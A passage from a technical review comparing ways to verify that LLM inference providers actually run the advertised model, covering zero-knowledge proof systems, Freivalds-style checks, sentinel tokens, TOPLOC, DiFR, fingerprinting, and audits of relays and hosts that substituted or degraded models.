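zkLLM's times in the table grow by about 360 seconds for each generated token, so Pal and colleagues evidently charged it for a separate proof of every forward pass. It doesn't need one. A forward pass gives logits at every position, so once the provider has written the reply, a single pass over the prompt and reply together shows what the model predicts at each step. The provider can prove that one pass and then show that each token of the reply follows from the logits before it. Gailly and colleagues take this approach in DeepProve, which certifies the finished output instead of retracing the generation step by step.

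zkLLM would gain a lot from this, because its proving time hardly depends on the length of the text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, quotes zkLLM's own result of 803 seconds for Llama-2-13B over 2,048 tokens. Scaled down to the size of Llama-2-7B, that is about 416 seconds, only an eighth more than the 370 seconds that Pal and colleagues measured for 128 tokens. Lim and Yong found the same pattern in their own proof system.

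One zkLLM proof for the 128-token prompt and the 100-token reply should therefore take about 370 to 380 seconds, compared with 2,260 seconds for Protocol 2. By this estimate, Protocol 2 is faster for replies up to about 17 tokens, and zkLLM is six times faster at 100 tokens. The estimate leaves out the small extra proof that the provider chose each token correctly.

Private inference can't save time in the same way because it generates the reply itself, and nobody can compute the 50th token until the user or the servers have chosen the 49th.

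### The trouble with key-value caching

Protocol 2's times show no sign of key-value caching, since the average over 100 tokens is 22.6 seconds per token, about the same as the time for a single token. Over those 100 passes the servers process 18,050 columns, whereas a server with a key-value cache and no sentinels would process 227.

The fresh sentinels at every step seem to make caching difficult. A cached step has only four new columns, so a provider can guess the real one a quarter of the time, compared with a 1 in 366,145 chance of guessing the arrangement in a full pass over 131 tokens.

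Attention creates a more serious weakness. The attention mask lets new sentinels attend only to one another, so they never use the stored keys and values of the real text. A provider could round these to a few bits, or keep only those from the most recent part of a long conversation, without ever changing a sentinel's logits.

The user could fix this by continuing one long sentinel sequence through the whole reply. Each step would add the next sentinel token, which attends to the earlier sentinels through their stored keys and values. A provider that rounded all the stored keys and values would then fail the check. But each step would have only two new columns, so a provider that altered one of them at random would pass half the time. The logit cache would also need entries hundreds of tokens long.

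Caching also increases the check's relative overhead. Three sentinels add about 2% to a pass over 128 tokens, but they raise the number of columns in a cached step from one to four. Pal and colleagues call the overhead marginal, which holds only in comparison with private inference that reprocesses the whole text for every token. Kanpak and Unat's encrypted GPT-2 ran more than twice as fast with a key-value cache, so a user who adopts the sentinel check may be giving up a large speed-up.

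### FlashProve

zkLLM was two years old when Pal and colleagues tested it, and proof systems have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source research prototype, on 2 November 2026. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes one exact set of weights, and then proves for each request that the committed model produced the answer. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so it works for closed models, which the sentinel check excludes.

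*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The prover runs on one H100 graphics processor, with 24 CPU cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.8 megabytes, and the user can check it in 17 to 21 seconds without a graphics processor. Requests can be at most 1,024 tokens long. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times plain inference.

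Two later papers give proving times for FlashProve that seem inconsistent. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. Solberg reports 223 seconds for 24 such prompts, or 9.3 seconds each.

Both figures are right. Razzaq quotes the performance guide in FlashProve's own repository, which lists 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. At those speeds, one 1,024-token request takes 58.8 seconds and a batch of 24 such requests takes 221 seconds. Batching accounts for the whole difference, because it spreads the work on the weights over many requests.

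"Tokens per second" can mislead because it counts every token in the text. Solberg points out that under FlashProve's default setting, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice for the next token. A batch of 24 therefore certifies 24 new tokens in 221 seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than being the top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply.

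### Sable and other proof systems

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply at once, including every generated token, the stopping rule and random sampling from an agreed seed. On one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, it took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token text with Qwen2.5-32B and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. Solberg tested it on prompts of random tokens followed by 16 generated ones, but found that the choice of words and the split between prompt and reply made little difference to the running time. These times exclude a one-off 24 minutes to compile the software.

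Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model in Solberg's own serving program, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit model in a well-optimized one. At rental prices, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. Moonshot charges about 0.8 cents to read that many tokens with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model, so a proof would still make up most of the total cost.

Sable's proofs are large, at 135 mebibytes for the 4,096-token text, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. They also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable, like the sentinel check, suits open-weight models.

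Both systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which doesn't always agree with the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the top token differs at 7% to 9% of positions. On Qwen3 models, Solberg found that accuracy on two standard tests, MMLU and GSM8K, stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original. The proof is reliable, but it covers a slightly different model, so it is meaningful to the user only if the provider serves that model.

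DeepProve proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, and Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 per minute by spreading the work over several machines. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, the shortest time among these newer systems, though the models are much smaller.

*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, reports a $20 million seed round for Attestable, which has published early results on a single H100. The same page cites a 2025 preprint whose method took 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. Sable takes about 0.023 seconds per token for a model four times the size, although it runs on a modern graphics processor.

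A provider can save more time by proving only part of the computation. Song's FlashProve-Next proves a random selection of the generated tokens. *NANOZK* makes a separate proof for each layer, so a user could also request proofs for a random few. Suppose a provider fixes all the values that pass between 64 layers, and the user then picks four layers at random to check. A provider that rounded the weights in every layer would be certain to fail, but one that altered a single layer would pass 94% of the time. Sentinels are likewise good at catching widespread changes and poor at catching isolated ones.

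### Time per parameter and token

The models, texts and processors in these tests differ so much that raw times are hard to compare. Solberg divides each time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For the sentinel check with Sigma, this gives

22.1 seconds / (6.7 billion × 131) ≈ 25 picoseconds

where a picosecond is a trillionth of a second. The table applies the same calculation to the other results. For mixture-of-experts models, it counts only the parameters that each token uses.

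| System | Model | Tokens | Processor | Seconds | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 2 with Sigma, one pass | Llama-2-7B | 131 | A100 | 22.1 | 25 |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 128 | A100 | 369.7 | 430 |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, one request | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | H100 | 58.8 | 3.6 |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 | 0.56 |
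| Sable, one text | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 | 0.69 |
| Sable, four texts | Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253.1 | 0.48 |
| Sable, one long text | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 | 0.75 |
| Sable, mixture of experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 | 6.27 |

The two zkLLM rows show how much text length matters. On 128 tokens, zkLLM is 17 times slower than Protocol 2 by this measure, but on 2,048 tokens it nearly matches Protocol 2's time on 131 tokens. Pal and colleagues tested zkLLM on short inputs, where it does worst. Sigma might also improve on longer inputs, but they report no times for longer ones.

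Sable's rate for Qwen2.5-32B is 33 to 52 times lower than Protocol 2's. Hardware accounts for some of the difference. Solberg notes that the RTX PRO 6000 has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and a faster clock. Text length probably matters too, because a proof's fixed computation is spread over fewer tokens when the text is short. Sigma, however, needs two servers, so its total processor time is about twice what you would infer from the table.

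The gap is much wider for generated text, because Protocol 2 runs a full pass for each new token. The 100-token reply takes 2,260 seconds and brings the text to 228 tokens, which works out to about 1,500 picoseconds per parameter per token. A Sable proof already covers the generated tokens.

Pal and colleagues' claim to outperform the best zero-knowledge proofs was therefore true only for very short replies, and it no longer holds against the systems of November 2026. But FlashProve, Sable and DeepProve all let the provider read the prompt, so they can't replace Pal and colleagues' method for a user who also needs privacy. Two systems that both hide the prompt and check the work are more relevant competitors.

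### Freivalds' check

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying weight matrices by vectors. Checking a product can be much easier than computing it. Freivalds' algorithm tests whether *AB* = *C* by drawing a random vector *r* and comparing (*r*ᵀ*A*)*B* with *r*ᵀ*C*. This replaces a product of two matrices with a few products of a matrix and a vector.

For a single vector *x*, the user checks a claimed answer *y* by comparing (*r*ᵀ*M*)*x* with *r*ᵀ*y*. Suppose *M* has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and *x* is (5, 6). The right answer is (16, 39), but the server returns (16, 40). With *r* = (1, 2), the user computes *r*ᵀ*M* = (8, 9) and multiplies it by *x* to get 94. The server's answer gives 16 + 2 × 40 = 96, so the user rejects it.

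A wrong answer passes only if the random numbers in *r* happen to cancel the error. In the 31-bit arithmetic that Merbaum and colleagues use, this happens about once in two billion tries. No amount of computing power helps the server, because *r* is generated only after the server has answered.

Computing *r*ᵀ*M* takes as much work as computing *Mx*, so this saves the user no work. An earlier system, Slalom, computed *r*ᵀ*M* once in advance and reused the secret *r* for later requests, but Merbaum and colleagues note that *r* leaks over repeated queries.

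### Maverick: spreading every error

Merbaum and colleagues call their system Maverick (unrelated to Meta's model of the same name). They first make the random vector sparse, with few nonzero entries, so the user needs only a few rows of *M*. But if the server gets one entry of *y* wrong, a sparse vector will usually miss it. With 40 of 4,096 entries checked, a server that altered one would pass 99% of the time. The sentinel check has the same weakness against a provider that changes a single column.

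Error-correcting codes can make small errors in matrix products easier to catch, but sentinels have no equivalent remedy. Such a code turns a list of numbers into a longer list, so that changing even one number in the original alters many entries in the longer one. For example, a code could turn a pair (*a*, *b*) into the ten numbers *a* + *kb*, for *k* from 0 to 9. The right answer (16, 39) and the wrong answer (16, 40) differ in only one of their two entries, so a random check of one entry misses the error half the time. After encoding, they differ in nine of the ten entries.

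The user can encode the server's answer quickly, but also needs the matching rows of an encoded matrix. For *k* = 3, the matching row is (2, 1) + 3 × (3, 4) = (11, 13). Multiplying it by *x* gives 133, but the server's answer encodes to 16 + 3 × 40 = 136, so the check fails. The encoded matrix doesn't depend on the prompt, so someone can prepare it once for each model. It contains no secrets, since anyone can recompute it from the public weights. The sentinel check's logit cache is similar in that respect.

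A model has hundreds of matrices, so combining even a few encoded rows for each is a lot of work in total. Maverick therefore has the server do this work too, as one large matrix product, and checks the result in the same way.

This check covers any error in a matrix product, even a change to a single number, whatever its cause. The user's own computer does the rest of the model's work, namely normalization, attention and the activation functions. The check needs no tolerance for rounding in the matrix products, because whole-number arithmetic gives an honest server and the user exactly the same answer. The loss of accuracy seems small. Merbaum and colleagues found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4.

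### Hiding the prompt from one server

In its simplest mode, Maverick only checks the server's work. The user sends a prompt that the server can read, and the server runs the model and streams back the result of every matrix product. The user's computer then replays the other steps. Judging by the model's dimensions, these results come to about 4.7 million numbers per token for Qwen3-32B, or 19 megabytes at four bytes each before compression.

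Merbaum and colleagues tested this mode over a 1-gigabit connection, using a laptop without a separate graphics processor and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte one. With Llama 4, which neither machine could run alone, the laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. With Qwen3-32B, the machines generated tokens 81 to 270 times faster than when they ran the model locally. That comparison somewhat favors Maverick, because the model didn't fit in either machine's memory. The speeds are still usable for chat, and the server does almost no extra work.

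The user hides the prompt by adding a random mask to each vector before sending it. In the example above, a mask of (1, 2) turns (5, 6) into (6, 8). The server multiplies that by *M* and returns (20, 50). The user subtracts *M* times the mask, which is (4, 11), and gets (16, 39).

Computing *M* times the mask directly would take as much work as the original product, so Maverick builds each mask by combining a few randomly chosen columns of a second public code. The product of *M* and that whole code is computed in advance, and the user adds up the corresponding columns to get *M* times the mask. The masks aren't truly random, so privacy depends on the dual-LPN assumption that such sparse combinations can't feasibly be distinguished from random vectors. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, but schemes of this type need care. Merbaum and colleagues found that one version of an earlier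 design, Slalom at the Carnival, could leak information about the user's input.

The private mode is much harder to use from home. Each matrix product depends on the result of the one before, so the user's computer and the server must exchange messages throughout the pass. With 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, a 10-millisecond round trip adds 3.2 seconds to every token, and a 60-millisecond round trip adds about 19 seconds. Maverick reduces the number of rounds, but Merbaum and colleagues still recommend this mode only for fast local links.

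Storage may be an obstacle too. The precomputed table for the masks needs at least as many entries as the weights, or the masks would not look random. The user can't ask the server for only the columns that make up a mask, since that would reveal the mask. A user who prepares masks locally therefore seems to need more storage than the whole model takes up.

Merbaum and colleagues tested private Maverick inside a data centre instead, where a trusted graphics processor passes work to an untrusted one beside it. With Qwen2.5-72B, the trusted processor took 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token. MOSAIC, a similar system that also hides the model's weights but doesn't check the results, took 43. MOSAIC's time includes preparing the masks, which Maverick's times leave out. Sigma takes 22 seconds per token with a model a tenth of the size. But a user who isn't in the data centre has to trust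 the processor there with the prompt, which brings back the weaknesses of enclaves.

### Hiding the prompt from two servers

Masks are much simpler with two servers. The user can send (6, 8) to one server and the mask (1, 2) to the other, then subtract the second answer from the first. Each server receives only random-looking numbers and does an ordinary multiplication, and nobody has to prepare a table of masks.

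*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a system for this setting. It keeps the prompt private as long as the two servers don't collude, and the user can detect a wrong result even if the servers don't follow their instructions. The user checks the result using data that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights.

They report that their system is 11 to 14 times faster than Sigma, and that the servers do no more work than for ordinary inference. That would be very hard if the servers had to compute softmax on hidden numbers, so the user's computer probably does the non-linear steps, as in Maverick. The user needs only 179 megabytes of storage for Llama 2-70B, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes.

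If the same speed-up held in Pal and colleagues' benchmark, a pass would take 1.6 to 2 seconds instead of 22. Protocol 2 with Sigma also needs two servers that don't collude, and it is slower and gives a weaker check. Its remaining advantage is that the user doesn't have to interact with the servers during each pass, which matters on a slow connection or a weak device.

| | What the user computes | What the user sends and receives | What the user stores |
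|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocol 2 with Sigma** | Labels and their predictions, plus the sentinels' logits | One request and one set of hidden states per token | Cache entries and the two trained layers |
| **Maverick, checking only** | Attention and other non-linear steps, plus the checks | One prompt out, then every matrix product back | Keys and values for the text, but not the full weights |
| **Maverick with privacy** | The same, plus the masks | A masked vector out and a result back for each round of matrix products | The same, plus masks or the table for making them |
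| **Gupta, Katz and Miers** | The check, and probably the non-linear steps | Messages to and from two servers | 179 megabytes for Llama 2-70B |

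## What has been seen in live services, and checks that need no encryption

Every check described so far takes extra computation or data, so it is worth using only if providers actually serve the wrong model. Several groups that tested live services in 2025 and 2026 found frequent problems at companies that resell closed models, but few clear substitutions among hosts of open-weight models.

### Resellers of closed models

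A reseller, or relay, forwards a user's request to another service and returns the reply. People use relays because they are cheaper, or because the official service isn't available in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three of these services, counting each model at each service as one endpoint, for a total of 24. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. They also tried LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, where it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time.

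Error rates that low can't explain 11 failures, but some of the matches are hard to believe. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, and such a substitution is unlikely to save money. Two GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, which a model with 9 billion parameters could hardly do. LLMmap probably detected real differences from the official service but misidentified the models that were running.

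Passing the test didn't guarantee good answers either. The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real one at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose 25 questions per model that the genuine model usually answers and cheaper ones often miss, and asked each question five times. Accuracy differed significantly from the official service's at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07).

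The worst relay got 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions right, compared with 100% for the official service, and did about as badly when the researchers retested it 11 to 18 days later. But seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model that they retested gained or lost a flag.

The test also misses some partial substitution. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The test detected the substitution only 4% of the time when they replaced a quarter of the answers, and 78% of the time when they replaced half. An unflagged relay could therefore be sending a substantial share of its traffic to a cheaper model.

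### Hosts of open-weight models

The most reassuring result comes from *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), which found that 92 of 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 open-weight models matched the advertised model. Parikh asked each endpoint 96 questions, such as "Name a bird", four times each and compared the one-word answers with the typical answers of 94 known models.

One of the other four was a clear substitution. An endpoint selling Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Gemma 4, a smaller model from Google, and when asked, its replies twice identified it as Gemma 4. OpenRouter's billing records confirm the substitution, because models split text into tokens differently. For three test messages, the records showed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which are exactly Gemma 4's counts, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and didn't address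 the counts. By 20 October 2026, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

One bad endpoint can affect many users. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a provider, and four came back with that endpoint's token counts.

One of the remaining three behaved like the advertised model with reasoning switched off. Parikh couldn't determine what the other two were running, and one of those was the model developer's own service.

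Audits that look for any difference give much higher failure rates. *One Token Is Enough* cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models gave replies statistically inconsistent with Meta's weights. In the paper's own data, 10 of 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did.

These figures don't contradict Parikh's. A heavily rounded copy of Llama is more like Llama than any other model, so it would pass Parikh's test and might fail Gao's. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, and 22 of the 96 stood out from those hosts, including 18 that had matched their advertised name. Outright substitution therefore seems rare on OpenRouter, but the audit gives little evidence of how many hosts compress their models.

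### Faults without dishonesty

Many differences have innocent causes. For example, a server may use a different chat template, the fixed text wrapped around a user's message to mark who is speaking. Parikh cites an audit in which 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter did not use the official template, and some included added instructions. The same work found that the method Gao and colleagues used rejects genuine models 67% of the time when a provider adds such instructions, so their 11 failures may include hosts that ran the right weights.

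Hosts can also make mistakes that seriously affect users. Karvonen and colleagues cite Moonshot's own tests of companies serving its Kimi K2 model. The way some of them called external tools was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version. The Anthropic bug that put Thai and Chinese characters into English replies also caused obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic was running its own model on its own service and had nothing to gain from the bug, yet the company took weeks to notice it. Routine checks of outputs would be useful even where nobody suspects cheating.

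None of these audits can establish intent. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, point out that a test of replies alone can't distinguish a substituted model from hidden instructions, added search tools or other changes to the service. A relay that buys from another relay may also be a victim itself, and a user who gets a wrong answer can't tell which company caused it.

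### TOPLOC: committing to hidden states

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run a stronger check than comparing answers. Under *TOPLOC*, the provider sends a small record of the model's internal numbers with each reply. Anyone who can run the model can then recompute those numbers to check the record.

Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the final hidden state and keeps the 128 numbers that are largest in absolute value, because rounding differences between machines affect these least. To save space, it stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through 128 points, each made from a number's position and its value. The 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and two more bytes of set-up information bring the record to 258 bytes.

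The verifier runs the model once on the prompt and reply together and compares the 128 numbers with its own. It rejects the reply if more than 38 differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude) or if the remaining digits differ too much.

In the experiments, honest runs on different graphics processors and attention programs produced at most 28 mismatched exponents, while running a different model produced at least 125. The check also caught hidden instructions, such as one telling the model to always praise tacos, which produced at least 67 mismatches. Sentinel tokens would miss that kind of tampering because they attend only to one another.

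*TOPLOC* reports 100% accuracy, but the researchers chose the limits after looking at the same error statistics, so the wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence than the perfect score. Compression is harder to detect because the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was so small that the verifier might need the same hardware and software as the provider.

*TOPLOC* also can't identify which model wrote the reply. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider saves nothing by having a lighter model write it, since the provider must still run the genuine model to produce the record. But they also note that processing a finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. Cheating this way might therefore take only a fifth to a third of the computing time needed to generate the reply with the genuine model, plus the lighter model's own time.

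### DiFR: replaying the reply

DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' own method, closes that gap with the shared random seed described earlier. When the provider and verifier pick different tokens, the verifier measures how much lower the provider's token scored than its own. In the earlier example, "rug" scored 2.4 and "mat" 2.1, so a provider that returned "mat" would get a penalty of 0.3. The verifier caps very large penalties and averages all penalties over many tokens.

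The researchers tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens per set-up. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test rates a faulty batch of tokens as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the largest model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, the AUC was 0.9993 with batches of 300 tokens.

That figure slightly overstates how well the test works, because it includes performance at unacceptably high false-alarm rates. Restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%, the score was 0.977. Smaller changes take more text to detect. When only the key-value cache was rounded to 8 bits, the score under the same restriction was 0.587 at 300 tokens and 0.93 at 3,000.

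The shared seed makes the test much harder to fool. Another test measures only how likely the tokens were, on average, under the genuine model. The researchers defeated this simpler test by adjusting a 4-bit model's temperature until the average matched, but DiFR still detected the substitution.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares hidden states as *TOPLOC* does, but compresses them by random projection. It detected 4-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. Like *TOPLOC*, it can't identify which model generated the words.

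In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also tried DiFR on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero so that each service always picked the most likely token, which meant they didn't need a seed. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each service and compared the scores with those of copies of the model they had compressed themselves.

Groq's service looked close to the uncompressed 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's looked like an 8-bit model, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. The study found no clear case of cheating, but it showed that services can run quite differently while selling the same model under the same name.

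### Single-token fingerprinting: one-word answers

A user with no graphics processor can still compare answers. The method in *One Token Is Enough* is to ask a model for things like a random number, colour or city, in four languages, and record how often it gives each answer. Models are bad at choosing randomly. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

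The user also collects answers to the same questions from a service known to be genuine, such as the developer's own, and measures how much the two sets of frequencies differ. Across 165 models, the full set of questions had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one cut-off the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. A shorter test of 240 questions had an error rate of 9.5% and costs at most a few cents.

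These figures come from comparing two halves of the same collection of answers, which is easier than a real audit. When the reference answers came from a different host, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The method needs few resources and can help find services worth investigating, but it is too unreliable to prove that a service is at fault.

### Passing the test and cheating elsewhere

A provider that recognises the test questions can pass by answering only those honestly. *One Token Is Enough* suggests rewording the questions and mixing them with ordinary requests, but does not test whether rewording changes the answers. Even then, a provider could send every request for a one-word reply to the genuine model, since short replies take little computation. Miao and colleagues' test would be even easier to spot, because its 250 requests repeat the same five multiple-choice prompts.

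A provider could also imitate the model it claims to run. *One Token Is Enough* argues that a provider able to copy a model's answers to arbitrary questions might as well run the model. But Wu and colleagues cite a method called GhostPrint that trains a weaker model to copy a stronger one's fingerprint, which requires far less than copying all of the stronger model's behavior.

Tests are harder for a provider to recognise when they use ordinary questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that works on such questions and needs only one request per prompt. The verifier compares each reply with many from a local copy of the model, typically 100, which requires a graphics processor. Karvonen and colleagues note that the test doesn't reliably detect 8-bit rounding. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider can weaken any test of this type by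 using a cheaper model for only a random share of requests.

*TOPLOC* and DiFR with a shared seed give the provider no test to recognise if the verifier chooses which replies to check after receiving them. Suppose the provider cheats on one reply in ten, and the verifier checks 50 replies out of 5,000. If each check is reliable, the provider has a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. The temperature-zero version of DiFR lacks this protection, because a provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

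| Check | Who needs a graphics processor | What the provider must do | Can the provider pass and cheat elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TOPLOC* | The verifier, to run the whole model | Send a record with every reply | Not if the verifier picks replies afterwards, but a cheap model can still write them |
| DiFR with a shared seed | The verifier, to run the whole model | Accept a seed and use a known sampling method | Not if the verifier picks replies afterwards |
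| DiFR at temperature zero | The verifier, to run the whole model | Nothing special | Yes, by cheating at other temperatures |
| Single-token fingerprinting | Nobody, given a trusted service to compare with | Nothing special | Yes, if it recognises the questions |
| Sentinel tokens | A trusted party, once, to build the cache | Run the model on encrypted prompts with the user's mask | Only if it can separate the sentinels from the real tokens |

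Pal and colleagues designed the hidden sentinels to remove this weakness. Checking replies afterwards also removes it and takes far less computation than encrypted inference, but it requires someone who can read the prompt and run the whole model. Sentinel tokens are therefore most useful to people who want to keep their prompts secret and can't run the model themselves.

Sentinel tokens would not help with most of the problems that Zhang and Wu found, because those relays mainly sell closed models, whose weights aren't public. For open-weight models, the provider would first have to offer private inference. The audits above all tested ordinary services that can read their users' prompts, so they don't show how well sentinel tokens would work in a live service.
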